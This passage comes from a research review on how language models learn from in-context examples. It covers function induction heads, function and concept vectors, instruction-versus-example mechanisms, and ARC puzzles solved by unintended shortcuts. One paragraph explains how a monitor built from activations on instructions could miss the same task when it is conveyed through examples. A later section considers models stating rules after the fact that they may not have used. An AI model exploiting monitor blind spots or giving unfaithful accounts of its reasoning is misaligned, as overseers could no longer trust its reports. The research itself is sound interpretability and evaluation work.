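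The size threshold from 2023 was evidently not a fundamental limit, so "cannot" seems too strong. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) found that a model of this size does learn to follow rearranged sentiment labels, but needs many more examples. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model flips its labels in some tasks when it reasons step by step. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion parameters can learn flipped labels in tasks that depend on understanding the text in the prompt.

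Examples can also override knowledge about the world. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 models on counting things in images where the true number contradicted what they had learned in training. Without examples, the models often gave the correct number a probability near zero. With 16 examples, that probability rose substantially, while the probabilities for ordinary images hardly changed. This is good evidence that examples can change what a model relies on, but the models already knew how to count.

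Models may also follow examples in a crude way. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) had models with up to 8 billion weights sort descriptions of animals into dogs, cats, birds and fish. The models were right 78% to 92% of the time with eight balanced examples and 45% to 73% of the time with random labels, a much larger drop than Min and colleagues had found. When all eight examples had the same wrong label, such as "cat" when the test item was a dog, the models were never right. Liu argues that they retrieve an answer from the labels in the prompt. But the rule "always answer cat" also fits eight "cat" labels, so a model that inferred rules might give the same answers.

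The effect of the order of the examples is harder to explain as rule induction. The same was true for GPT-4 on Lake and Baroni's test. In a version with only dogs and cats, Liu replaced one of the eight misleading examples with a correctly labelled dog. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% when this example came last, but stayed at 0% when it came first.

Finding the possible labels and choosing among them depend on different parts of the model. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) showed this in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* by disabling attention heads in Llama-3 8B. Disabling the 3% of heads that most promoted the whole set of labels reduced the share of answers that belonged to the set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the 3% that most favoured the correct label over the others reduced accuracy by about 30 points, but roughly 90% of answers were still among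 the possible labels. Yang, Cho and Inoue call the first group task recognition heads and the second task learning heads, though finding the set of labels is only part of what Pan and colleagues meant by recognising a task.

### How a model infers "add one"

In most of these tests, the model only has to choose among words already in the prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) instead uses false sums, whose answers the model has to calculate. After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", a model that has inferred "add one" should complete "3+3=" with 7, while one that keeps to ordinary arithmetic should give 6. All six open models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion weights, learned to add one, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples. The correct answer never appeared among the examples' answers, so the models couldn't have copied it from there.

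To find out where the extra one comes from, Ye and colleagues applied a method called path patching to Google's Gemma-2 9B. They began with two prompts:

| Prompt | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| True sums | 1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3= | 6 |
| False sums | 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3= | 7 |

They then ran the false sums again with one attention head's output copied from the true sums. In ordinary activation patching, such a change can affect everything the model computes afterwards, but in path patching the experimenter lets it reach only one destination, such as the final output or another head. This shows which components pass information to which.

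If a head helps to add one, the copied output should move the model back towards 6. Let *F* be the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7. Apart from its sign, the measure that Ye and colleagues used is

$$\frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{false}}}{F_{\text{true}} - F_{\text{false}}}$$

Suppose *F* is −2 for the false sums and 6 for the true ones. If patching a head raises *F* from −2 to 0, the model has moved 2/8, or 25%, of the way back to ordinary addition.

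Ye and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. With the final output as the destination, ten heads had an effect of more than 2%. Some of these were in the last two layers and seemed to combine information from other heads. The rest, which the researchers call function induction heads, attended from the last equals sign to the answers in the examples. One of them, head 7 in layer 39, had an effect of 27%. To find out where the function induction heads get their information, the researchers then made them the destination. They found a group of heads that attend from each example's answer to the equals sign just before it.

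These connections suggest how the model infers the rule. At the equals sign in "1+1=3", the model has already computed that the next token should be 2. The next token is 3, and the heads that attend from it back to the equals sign can register that it is one more than predicted. At the last equals sign, the function induction heads retrieve this difference and apply it to the new sum, whereas an ordinary induction head would retrieve the token 3.

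Further tests support this account. Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the outputs the same heads produced on true sums. Accuracy on the false sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

They also added the heads' outputs to a prompt with no sums in it, such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. The heads turned out to supply different parts of the operation:

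| Head | General effect | Effect when the number is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 39, head 7 | Raises the next number | Makes 4 more likely |
| Layer 32, head 1 | Raises all larger digits | Makes 4 to 9 more likely |
| Layer 28, head 6 | Lowers the previous number | Makes 2 less likely |
| Layer 24, head 9 | Lowers the number itself | Makes 3 less likely |

Nine such heads together made the model add one. When the examples were off by two, or too small instead of too large, the heads' effects changed to match. The heads therefore seem to carry whatever small difference the examples show, rather than a fixed "add one" that the examples switch on.

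The account is incomplete. Ye and colleagues found the heads in prompts with only four examples, where Gemma got 33% of the false sums right, and their circuit doesn't fully reproduce the model's behaviour. They also found the same three groups of heads in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, although the signals from the heads in Mistral's last layers were weaker. On the scale from copying to inference, adding one to a sum counts as combining known operations, like completing an ABA pattern. It is more impressive, though, because the model has to compare each example with the answer it would normally give to work out which operation to add.

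### The same heads in base-8 addition

The six heads also contribute to other tasks that require the model to shift its usual answer. Ye and colleagues tested sums that were off by two, multiple-choice questions where the answer moves on by one letter, a cipher that turns "c" into "e", and addition in base 8. Replacing the heads' outputs substantially lowered accuracy on all four. The model still got some of the multiple-choice and cipher answers right, so other heads must help with those tasks.

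Base-8 addition is the most informative case, because the shift depends on a condition. In base 8, the digits go from 0 to 7 and "10" means eight. A two-digit answer is the ordinary sum, plus 2 if the last digits total 8 or more. Ordinary addition gives 13 + 35 = 48, for example, but 3 + 5 is 8, so the base-8 answer is 50.

Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 100 prompts of each of the following kinds, with 32 examples in each prompt:

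| Last digits | Example | Ordinary answer | Base-8 answer | Model changed the right digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total less than 8 | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93% (no change needed) |
| Total 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 16% |
| Total 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 14% |

Gemma had not inferred the rule. It usually gave the ordinary answer, and sometimes made a change where none was needed. If the three kinds of sum were equally common, it would be right about which digits to change, if any, 41% of the time, compared with 33% for a model that always did ordinary addition. When the six heads' outputs were replaced, Gemma always gave the ordinary answer, so the few changes it made depended on those heads.

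Ye and colleagues describe this as an unintended shortcut that accuracy scores can hide. The model had partly learned what change to make, but not when to make it. Developers who use examples to teach an exception to a rule could run into the same problem, especially if they mostly test cases where the exception doesn't apply. A current model would probably do better at base 8, which is a standard topic in mathematics and computing.

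### When the data or the wording changes

Other studies have tested the limits of in-context learning by varying many tasks at once. Niu and colleagues found that models copy rare tokens less reliably than common ones. They also varied the layout of their random-token tasks. In one version, a repeated string is interrupted by different random tokens each time, and the model has to recognise it anyway. In another, the model has to copy the word at a given position in a list of four. In the last, it has to give a label that depends on which of two marker words appears in a list.

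| Task | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated string | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| The same, with ten random tokens inserted | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Copy the first word of four | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Copy the second word | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Copy the third word | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Copy the last word | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| Find the marker word, with no other words | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Find the marker word among ten others | 66.9% | 71.8% |

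"Copy the second word" is as simple a rule as "copy the last word", but the models did far worse at it. Niu and colleagues take results like these as evidence that in-context learning doesn't run a symbolic algorithm. But the models may have inferred the right rule and then miscounted the words, and accuracy alone can't separate these explanations. Miscounting wouldn't explain the gap between common and rare tokens. Niu and colleagues found that this gap narrowed early in Pythia's training and then stabilised without closing.

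De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, varied the instructions and the data instead. The nine tasks included deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has an even number of zeros, and whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 with 0 to 100 examples in the prompt.

In one test, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy was very low with few examples, sometimes zero, but with enough examples it came close to the accuracy with real instructions. This suggests that many examples can make instructions almost unnecessary. Accuracy did not recover in the same way when de Wynter also put random words into worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, where it averaged 23%.

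In another test, the rule stayed the same but the test questions came from a different distribution than the examples. For instance, the strings might have a different mix of ones and zeros, which is irrelevant to whether the number of zeros is even. Accuracy fell as the difference grew, nearly three times as steeply with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain description of the task. De Wynter concludes that models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt and do not reliably learn the task.

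The evidence for this is mixed. The average declines were small and varied a lot between tasks. In some tasks, such as the mazes, the new questions also differed in size, so they may simply have been harder. Results also differed widely between tasks that seem equally demanding in theory. A simple machine with no memory beyond its current state could find a fixed sequence of letters in a string or check a path through a maze, but the models' best average accuracy was 94% on the first task and 63% on the second.

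De Wynter did not test reasoning models, which might do better, but expects that they would still be sensitive to changes in the data. In the main results, de Wynter also counted answers in the wrong format as wrong. When de Wynter separated the two kinds of error, the greater sensitivity of step-by-step reasoning became hard to see, so some models may have found the right answer but written it in the wrong format.

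## The same task in another format or as an instruction

De Wynter's tests suggested that a set of examples can often replace an instruction. For instance, the correct answer to both "Give the opposite of this word: clean" and "hot: cold; big: small; clean:" is "dirty". If a model turns both prompts into the same internal representation of the task, testing it with one should be a good guide to how it behaves with the other. Researchers have found both shared and separate mechanisms, and their results depend partly on how they chose which attention heads to examine.

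### A vector that sets off a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced the kind of vector that Wessel later added to the ABA circuit. To make one for antonyms, they ran a model on many antonym prompts that it completed correctly and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers, so that "hot" might come with "small" and the examples no longer showed any relation. In these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the good prompts. The effect of a head *h* is the change in the probability of the right answer:

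$$\text{effect}(h) = p(\text{dirty} \mid \text{shuffled},\ h \text{ replaced}) - p(\text{dirty} \mid \text{shuffled})$$

Only a few heads had a large effect on average across tasks. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, Todd and colleagues kept the top 10 of 448. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on antonym prompts:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{antonym}} = \sum_{h\, \in\, \text{top heads}} \bar{\mathbf{a}}_h$$

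The experimenter injects the vector **v** by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. On six tasks without any examples, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer with ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so it seems to trigger a computation in the layers that follow rather than contain the answer.

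Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, got a similar result using the whole residual stream instead of selected heads. They ended a prompt of examples with a dummy query, such as "plum", and an arrow. They copied the residual stream vector at that arrow into a run that contained only a new query and an arrow. The models kept 80–90% of the accuracy that examples normally gave, compared with 10–20% without the copied vector. When the prompt's examples showed one task and the vector came from another, the models usually performed the vector's task. With examples of the past tense and a vector for "-ing" forms, 95% of answers were the correct "-ing" form.

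### One concept in three formats

Because function vectors work in such different prompts, researchers often treated them as the model's abstract concept of a task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this with seven concepts, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect. Each concept was presented as open-ended questions in English, in French or Spanish, and as multiple-choice questions in English. For example, one multiple-choice question gives "unveil" with the options "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal", and the correct answer is "(d)". The models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 7 to 72 billion weights.

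Opiełka and colleagues compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different concepts had an average similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. Vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. The vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice answers were words, so the difference wasn't only due to one format needing a word and the other a letter.

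The researchers then looked for heads that do represent a concept in the same way across formats, using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they compared its outputs for every pair of the 1,050 prompts. They also made a table with a 1 for each pair that shares a concept and a 0 for every other pair. A head scores well if its similarities rank the pairs in roughly the same order as this table does. Here is how it works for four prompts, with invented similarities:

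| Pair of prompts | Same concept? | Head that tracks concepts | Head that tracks formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Plural open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
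| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.0 | 0.05 |

The first head's rank correlation with the second column is 0.83, the highest possible given the ties, and the second head's is −0.21.

Adding up the outputs of the best-scoring heads gives a concept vector. Concept vectors from Llama 3.1 70B grouped mainly by concept, though they kept some trace of the format. In all four models, none of the top five heads for concept vectors was among the top five for function vectors. But in Llama 3.1 8B, 28 heads were in the top 100 for both, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

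### Steering with the two kinds of vector

To compare what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues gave the models ambiguous prompts, with three pairs of English antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, then a query. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally continued with the translation. It gave a 49% probability to the first token of the French word and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector taken from one of the three formats. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

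| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), which begin French words for "sweet" | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

Function vectors encoded the format of the prompts they came from as well as the concept. A function vector from multiple-choice questions made the model start an answer like "(d)", though the new prompt had no options. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French almost as much as those from French prompts did, so they seem to carry a general signal for answering in a foreign language. With concept vectors, the prompt determined the language of the answer. When the ambiguous prompt contained Spanish antonyms, a concept vector from English prompts made the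 Spanish antonym more likely.

Across all the concepts, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects when the formats differed. But concept vectors did almost nothing in prompts without examples. They could strengthen a concept already in the prompt but couldn't introduce one.

Activation patching didn't identify the concept heads either, even when Opiełka and colleagues copied activity between formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, the heads with the largest effects always included some function-vector heads and never the top concept heads. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models represent concepts abstractly, but that these representations are largely distinct from those that drive in-context learning. They suggest that concept heads might detect a relation that function-vector heads then apply, or might belong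 to a backup circuit.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026), found that the concept heads matter more than this suggests. The researchers gave 17 models patterns such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word is "risk", and removed heads in order of their scores. Removing function heads reduced performance by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads did, and removing concept heads reduced it by up to 20.7 points more. This was a different task, and the concept heads' effect peaked only after the researchers had removed about a fifth of all heads. The abstract representation still doesn't seem to be the main driver of performance, but it does seem to play some role.

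Activity from one format can trigger the task in another even when the two function vectors are at right angles. In the same patching experiment, copying one head's activity from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised the probability of the right answer by as much as 23 percentage points. Copying from the open-ended prompts into the multiple-choice ones had an effect of at most 2 points.

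*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found much the same with different wordings of a question. Nadaf extracted vectors for 12 tasks from eight wordings each, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", and injected them into prompts with other wordings. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy for the best tasks fell by less than 10 points compared with matching wordings. Across six models, once Nadaf accounted for the task, cosine similarity explained at most 1.1% of the variation in how well vectors transferred. This doesn't contradict Opiełka and colleagues, because none of the wordings was multiple choice. Every wording also named or described the task, so the receiving prompt already helped the model identify it.

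### Instructions compared with examples

An instruction differs more from a set of examples than one question format does from another. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the method for function vectors to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". The original method shuffles the answers in the examples to create an uninformative prompt for comparison, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. They therefore replaced the instruction with random tokens, ordinary text or an instruction for another task, each about as probable as the original. Across about 50 tasks, the resulting vectors raised the best models' accuracy on prompts without instructions or examples from under 20% to over 50%.

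The researchers then compared the 20 most important heads for instructions with the 20 most important for examples. The lists shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, both before and after the models were trained to follow instructions. Most of the heads differ, but the overlap is more than chance would explain, since unrelated lists would share less than one head on average. The effects of instructions were also less concentrated in a few heads than the effects of examples.

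Adding both vectors to the same layer usually worked better than adding one. Davidson and colleagues take this to support the common practice of giving a model both instructions and examples. However, adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, so part of the benefit may come from making a larger change to the layer rather than from combining different information.

The two methods also depend on training to different degrees. In the OLMo-2 models, function vectors from examples worked in every version, including the base model, which has had no fine-tuning. Vectors from instructions became more effective after developers fine-tuned the model on sample responses, and again after they trained it on people's preferences. But in three of the base models, an instruction vector from the fine-tuned version raised accuracy nearly to that version's level. The base models could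 evidently carry out the tasks but were worse at identifying them from an instruction.

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. OLMo-2 models form a summary of the instruction at its last token, before they process the question. Models without fine-tuning form these summaries too, but only fine-tuned models use them to select which later computations handle the question.

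*Causal Head Gating* (2025) provides more direct evidence that a model can lose one way of receiving a task and keep the other. Its method learns which heads to switch off so that a model fails at tasks given as examples but still succeeds when it has an instruction, or the reverse. The experimenters fitted these choices on five tasks and tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a sixth. The results for turning singular nouns into plurals were:

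| What the method switched off | Accuracy from examples | Accuracy from an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 98% |
| Heads needed for instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Heads needed for examples | 0% | 21% |

The method had not used plurals to choose the heads, so it must have disabled something general about learning from examples or following instructions. The separation was less clean for some tasks, including this one in the bottom row. The instruction prompts also contained one example. Because the method searches for heads that separate the two abilities, it shows that they can be separated but not how much they share in normal use.

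### Heads that name the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a representation that instructions and examples do share. They converted the outputs of individual attention heads into the words those outputs most favoured. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some heads favoured words that describe the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms and "cities" for capitals. On average over 17 tasks, 73% of these "lexical task heads" were active for both instructions and examples.

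The heads also affected the answers. The prompt "Japan:" alone doesn't indicate that the user wants a capital. Copying in the heads' average activity from either an instruction or a set of examples made the right answer more likely, and the two sources had similar effects. Activity from prompts about currencies didn't make the right answer more likely. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

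This conflicts less with Davidson and colleagues' results than it may seem, because the lexical task heads are mostly different from the function-vector heads. Choosing heads by their effect on answers in one type of prompt finds heads specific to that type, while choosing heads that promote words describing the task is more likely to find ones common to all prompts that convey it. The criterion for lexical task heads was also lenient, since a head qualified if one of the ten words it promoted most matched a list of task words in at least 10% of prompts.

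Counting heads is a crude measure. *Patches of Nonlinearity* reports that copying instruction summaries at two layers together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of copying each one alone, so methods that test one component at a time can miss important ones. A shared head may also do different things in different tasks. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes a group of heads that works against the correct answer on one task but supports it on antonyms.

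Yang and colleagues use the shared lexical task heads to explain why behaviour varies with the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same antonyms could differ by a factor of four depending on the wording and the number of examples. Prompts that led to correct answers activated these heads more strongly, and increasing the heads' activity corrected some of the wrong answers. Examples can also activate a competing task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", because a North Korean missile fits both "product and maker" and "product and country". An instruction to name the maker would have ruled out "product and country".

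### What success in one form tells you

For ordinary behaviour on familiar tasks, I think success with an instruction is useful evidence that a model will also succeed with examples, even though it may use different mechanisms to follow the same rule. Function vectors transfer well between wordings, instructions and examples use some of the same heads, and with all its heads active, the model in the plurals experiment was right 98% of the time with either prompt. Different mechanisms often produce the same answer, presumably because training rewarded that answer in both forms.

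But nothing in the 98% figures suggested that one ability could change without the other. Agreement between two forms is much weaker evidence about how a model will behave after it is changed than about how it behaves now. For example, fine-tuning might weaken a model's ability to follow a rule given as an instruction but not its ability to follow the same rule given through examples, and a test in one form would miss the difference. None of these experiments tested whether fine-tuning does this, but the possibility is a reason to test both forms.

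A model can represent a task similarly across formats and still fail at it when the format changes. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) found that models that process both text and images produced similar vectors for the same task, whether it was presented through written examples, images or instructions. Yet when one model, Idefics2, received written examples and then a question about an image, it was right only 18% of the time and often just described the image. Accuracy rose to 51% when the researchers took the vector from the same written examples and inserted it while the model processed the image. The examples had produced a usable representation of the task, but the model often failed to apply it to the image.

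Davidson and colleagues expect that it will be hard to identify a task from a model's internal activity if the task's representation depends on how the user presents it. If developers build a monitor from the model's activity during written instructions, it could miss the same task when a user conveys it through examples. Translating this activity into words may not solve the problem, because Nadaf found function vectors that worked more than 90% of the time but corresponded to no coherent set of words. Yang and colleagues' lexical task heads would be easier to monitor, but they had only a small effect on some tasks. Nearly all the tasks in these experiments were also simple, with answers of a word or two.

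## Puzzles solved by the wrong rule

Naming capitals and antonyms requires only rules that a model has met many times in training. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test whether a solver can infer unfamiliar rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Many of the puzzles combine several ideas, so Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, wrote simpler puzzles, each centred on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each concept has ten puzzles, with three test grids per puzzle.

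Measured by correct answers, the first two versions of ARC are nearly solved. In late November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, listed the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on the original puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and 91% to 96% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's contest for systems that work offline on hidden puzzles, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) to 91.25% a year later (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). But a solver can produce the right grid using a rule the puzzle's designer didn't intend.

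### Two rules for one row of colours

Models usually receive the grids as numbers, with one digit for each of ten colours. Here is a small puzzle modelled on one from ConceptARC:

| | Colours | Digits | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, red, grey, red, red | 2 2 5 2 2 | grey (5) |
| Example 2 | blue, yellow, orange | 1 4 7 | yellow (4) |
| Test | red, magenta, brown | 2 6 9 | ? |

The intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. On the original puzzle, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule: find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits both examples above. In the first, 5 is the only value that occurs once. In the second, all three values occur once, and 4 is the second smallest.

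Both rules give magenta for the test row, so a correct answer doesn't distinguish them. A row of green, cyan and magenta (3 8 6) would distinguish them, because the middle colour is cyan but the second smallest digit is 6 (magenta). The digits are arbitrary labels, and magenta isn't larger or smaller than green, so someone looking at the colours couldn't state the shortcut.

### The rules behind correct answers

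Claude's rule comes from *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave all 480 ConceptARC tests to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for both the rule and the output grid. The models received the puzzles as text or as images and could run Python code. The researchers classified each rule by hand as intended (it uses the concept the designers had in mind), unintended (it fits the examples in some other way) or wrong (it doesn't fit the examples). For comparison, they used earlier answers from people recruited online, who had seen the puzzles as images.

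| Solver and format | Correct answers | Of these: intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
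| People, images | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

When given the puzzles as text, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 9% for people. The human figures leave out the 19% of rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. The percentages for Claude and Gemini on images are unreliable because each model got only about 30 answers right.

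Many of the unintended rules relied on the digits. In a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, for example, Gemini sorted the objects by size and then by colour code. Other rules used a visual feature in place of the concept. In a puzzle about finding the bottom shape in a pile, Claude chose the shape that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it.

Perhaps people would use the same shortcuts if they saw digits instead of colours. Nobody has tested this, and Beger and colleagues reply that they dispute only the assumption that a high score shows humanlike abstraction. When they gave o3 the puzzles as images, without Python, it produced 59 correct answers over two runs, and only 4 of them came with an unintended rule. With Python, which lets a model convert an image into numbers, 37 of 227 correct answers did. This hints that working with digits makes shortcuts more likely,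 although the puzzles o3 could solve without Python were probably easier.

When the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in a preliminary test, GPT-5.2's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. The change should hardly affect a solver that had inferred rules about shapes and colours. But the symbols may also be harder for a model to read, so lost shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

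### Why accuracy can be too high or too low

A model can also state the intended rule and still get the grid wrong. Counting the intended rules behind all answers, whether correct or not, gives a different picture from accuracy:

| Model | Text: correct answers | Text: intended rules | Images: correct answers | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |
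| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |

When the puzzles are presented as text, accuracy overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended concept, because they often produced correct grids using unintended rules. When the puzzles are presented as images, accuracy understates how often all three models found the concept. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place, and a single wrong cell makes an answer incorrect. These visual errors affected between 49% and 77% of their answers.

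Claude is an exception with text. It relied on shortcuts less than the other two models and often found the intended rule but failed to produce the right grid. These failures roughly offset the grids it got right through shortcuts. Accuracy can therefore be close to the rate at which a model finds the intended rule just because the two kinds of error cancel out, and the score alone doesn't show when that happens.

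### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers had already argued about shortcuts in letter-string analogies. If "abc" changes to "abd", how should "pqrs" change? The usual answer is "pqrt", but *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) points out that "pqrd" also follows a rule, which is to replace the last letter with "d".

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved such problems about as well as people. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) suspected that GPT-3 was reproducing its training data, which contain the ordinary alphabet many times. They tested altered alphabets, as did Lewis and Mitchell (2024) in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. If the altered alphabet begins "g t m b k r" and "g t m" changes to "g t b", then "m b k" should change to "m b r". A model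 that uses the ordinary alphabet instead would answer "m b l". People still did well with altered alphabets, but the GPT models did much worse than with the ordinary one.

Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models' problem was counting. Finding the next letter in a shuffled alphabet requires locating a letter in a list and moving along from it. When GPT-4 could run code to do this, it solved the problems at roughly the human level.

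This is a good reply to the charge that GPT-4 couldn't infer the rule, because GPT-4 had to know what to count before it could write the code. But the critics are partly right, because GPT-4's earlier success with the ordinary alphabet didn't show that it could carry out the rule on an unfamiliar list. It had memorised which letter follows which, so it didn't need to count.

Later results are also mixed. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* compared 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The children and adults transferred easily from the Latin alphabet to Greek letters and to a list of symbols, but the models did not. Musker and colleagues (2025) tested analogies between words and strings of characters. The best models matched people in several conditions but differed from them in how they responded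 to some variations and distractions. Current models can count step by step or run code, so they would probably do much better on all of these tests.

### Stating a rule and applying it

Beger and colleagues' classification depends on a model's stated rule being the one it used. The models stated their rules in the final answer, after they had finished reasoning, so a rule could be a made-up justification. So the researchers checked whether each grid followed from the rule stated with it. With text, it did in 92% to 98% of cases.

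When a grid is correct, a match with the stated rule is only weak evidence that the model used that rule. In the row puzzle, a model could use the shortcut, state the intended rule and produce a grid that matches both. A match with a wrong grid is stronger evidence, because a rule unrelated to the model's reasoning would rarely fit its mistakes. o3's rules matched 98% of its grids, and only 76% of the grids were correct, so most of its wrong grids must have matched too. The stated rules are probably a fair guide to how o3 got its answers, although it could sometimes have produced a grid first and then found a rule to fit it.

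A model may state different rules for the same puzzle on different attempts. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 tests three times, each model's three rules for a test fell into the same class only about 55% of the time. A rule stated in one attempt therefore doesn't show that the model has a settled way of solving the puzzle.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, examined whether newer models can use a rule in different ways. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to do five things with each puzzle's rule:

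- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

On 400 public ARC puzzles, the models gave the correct output grid for 63% to 89% of them but succeeded at all five requests for 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they succeeded at all five for 1% to 8%. People would also do worse on five requests than on one, but there are no human results to show how much worse.

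The researchers conclude that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. On public puzzles where a model's program worked but its answer to a separate request was wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer 21% of the time. This low agreement is unsurprising, because a correct program should nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. But it does show that the models weren't usually making these mistakes by consistently following some other rule that also solved the puzzle.

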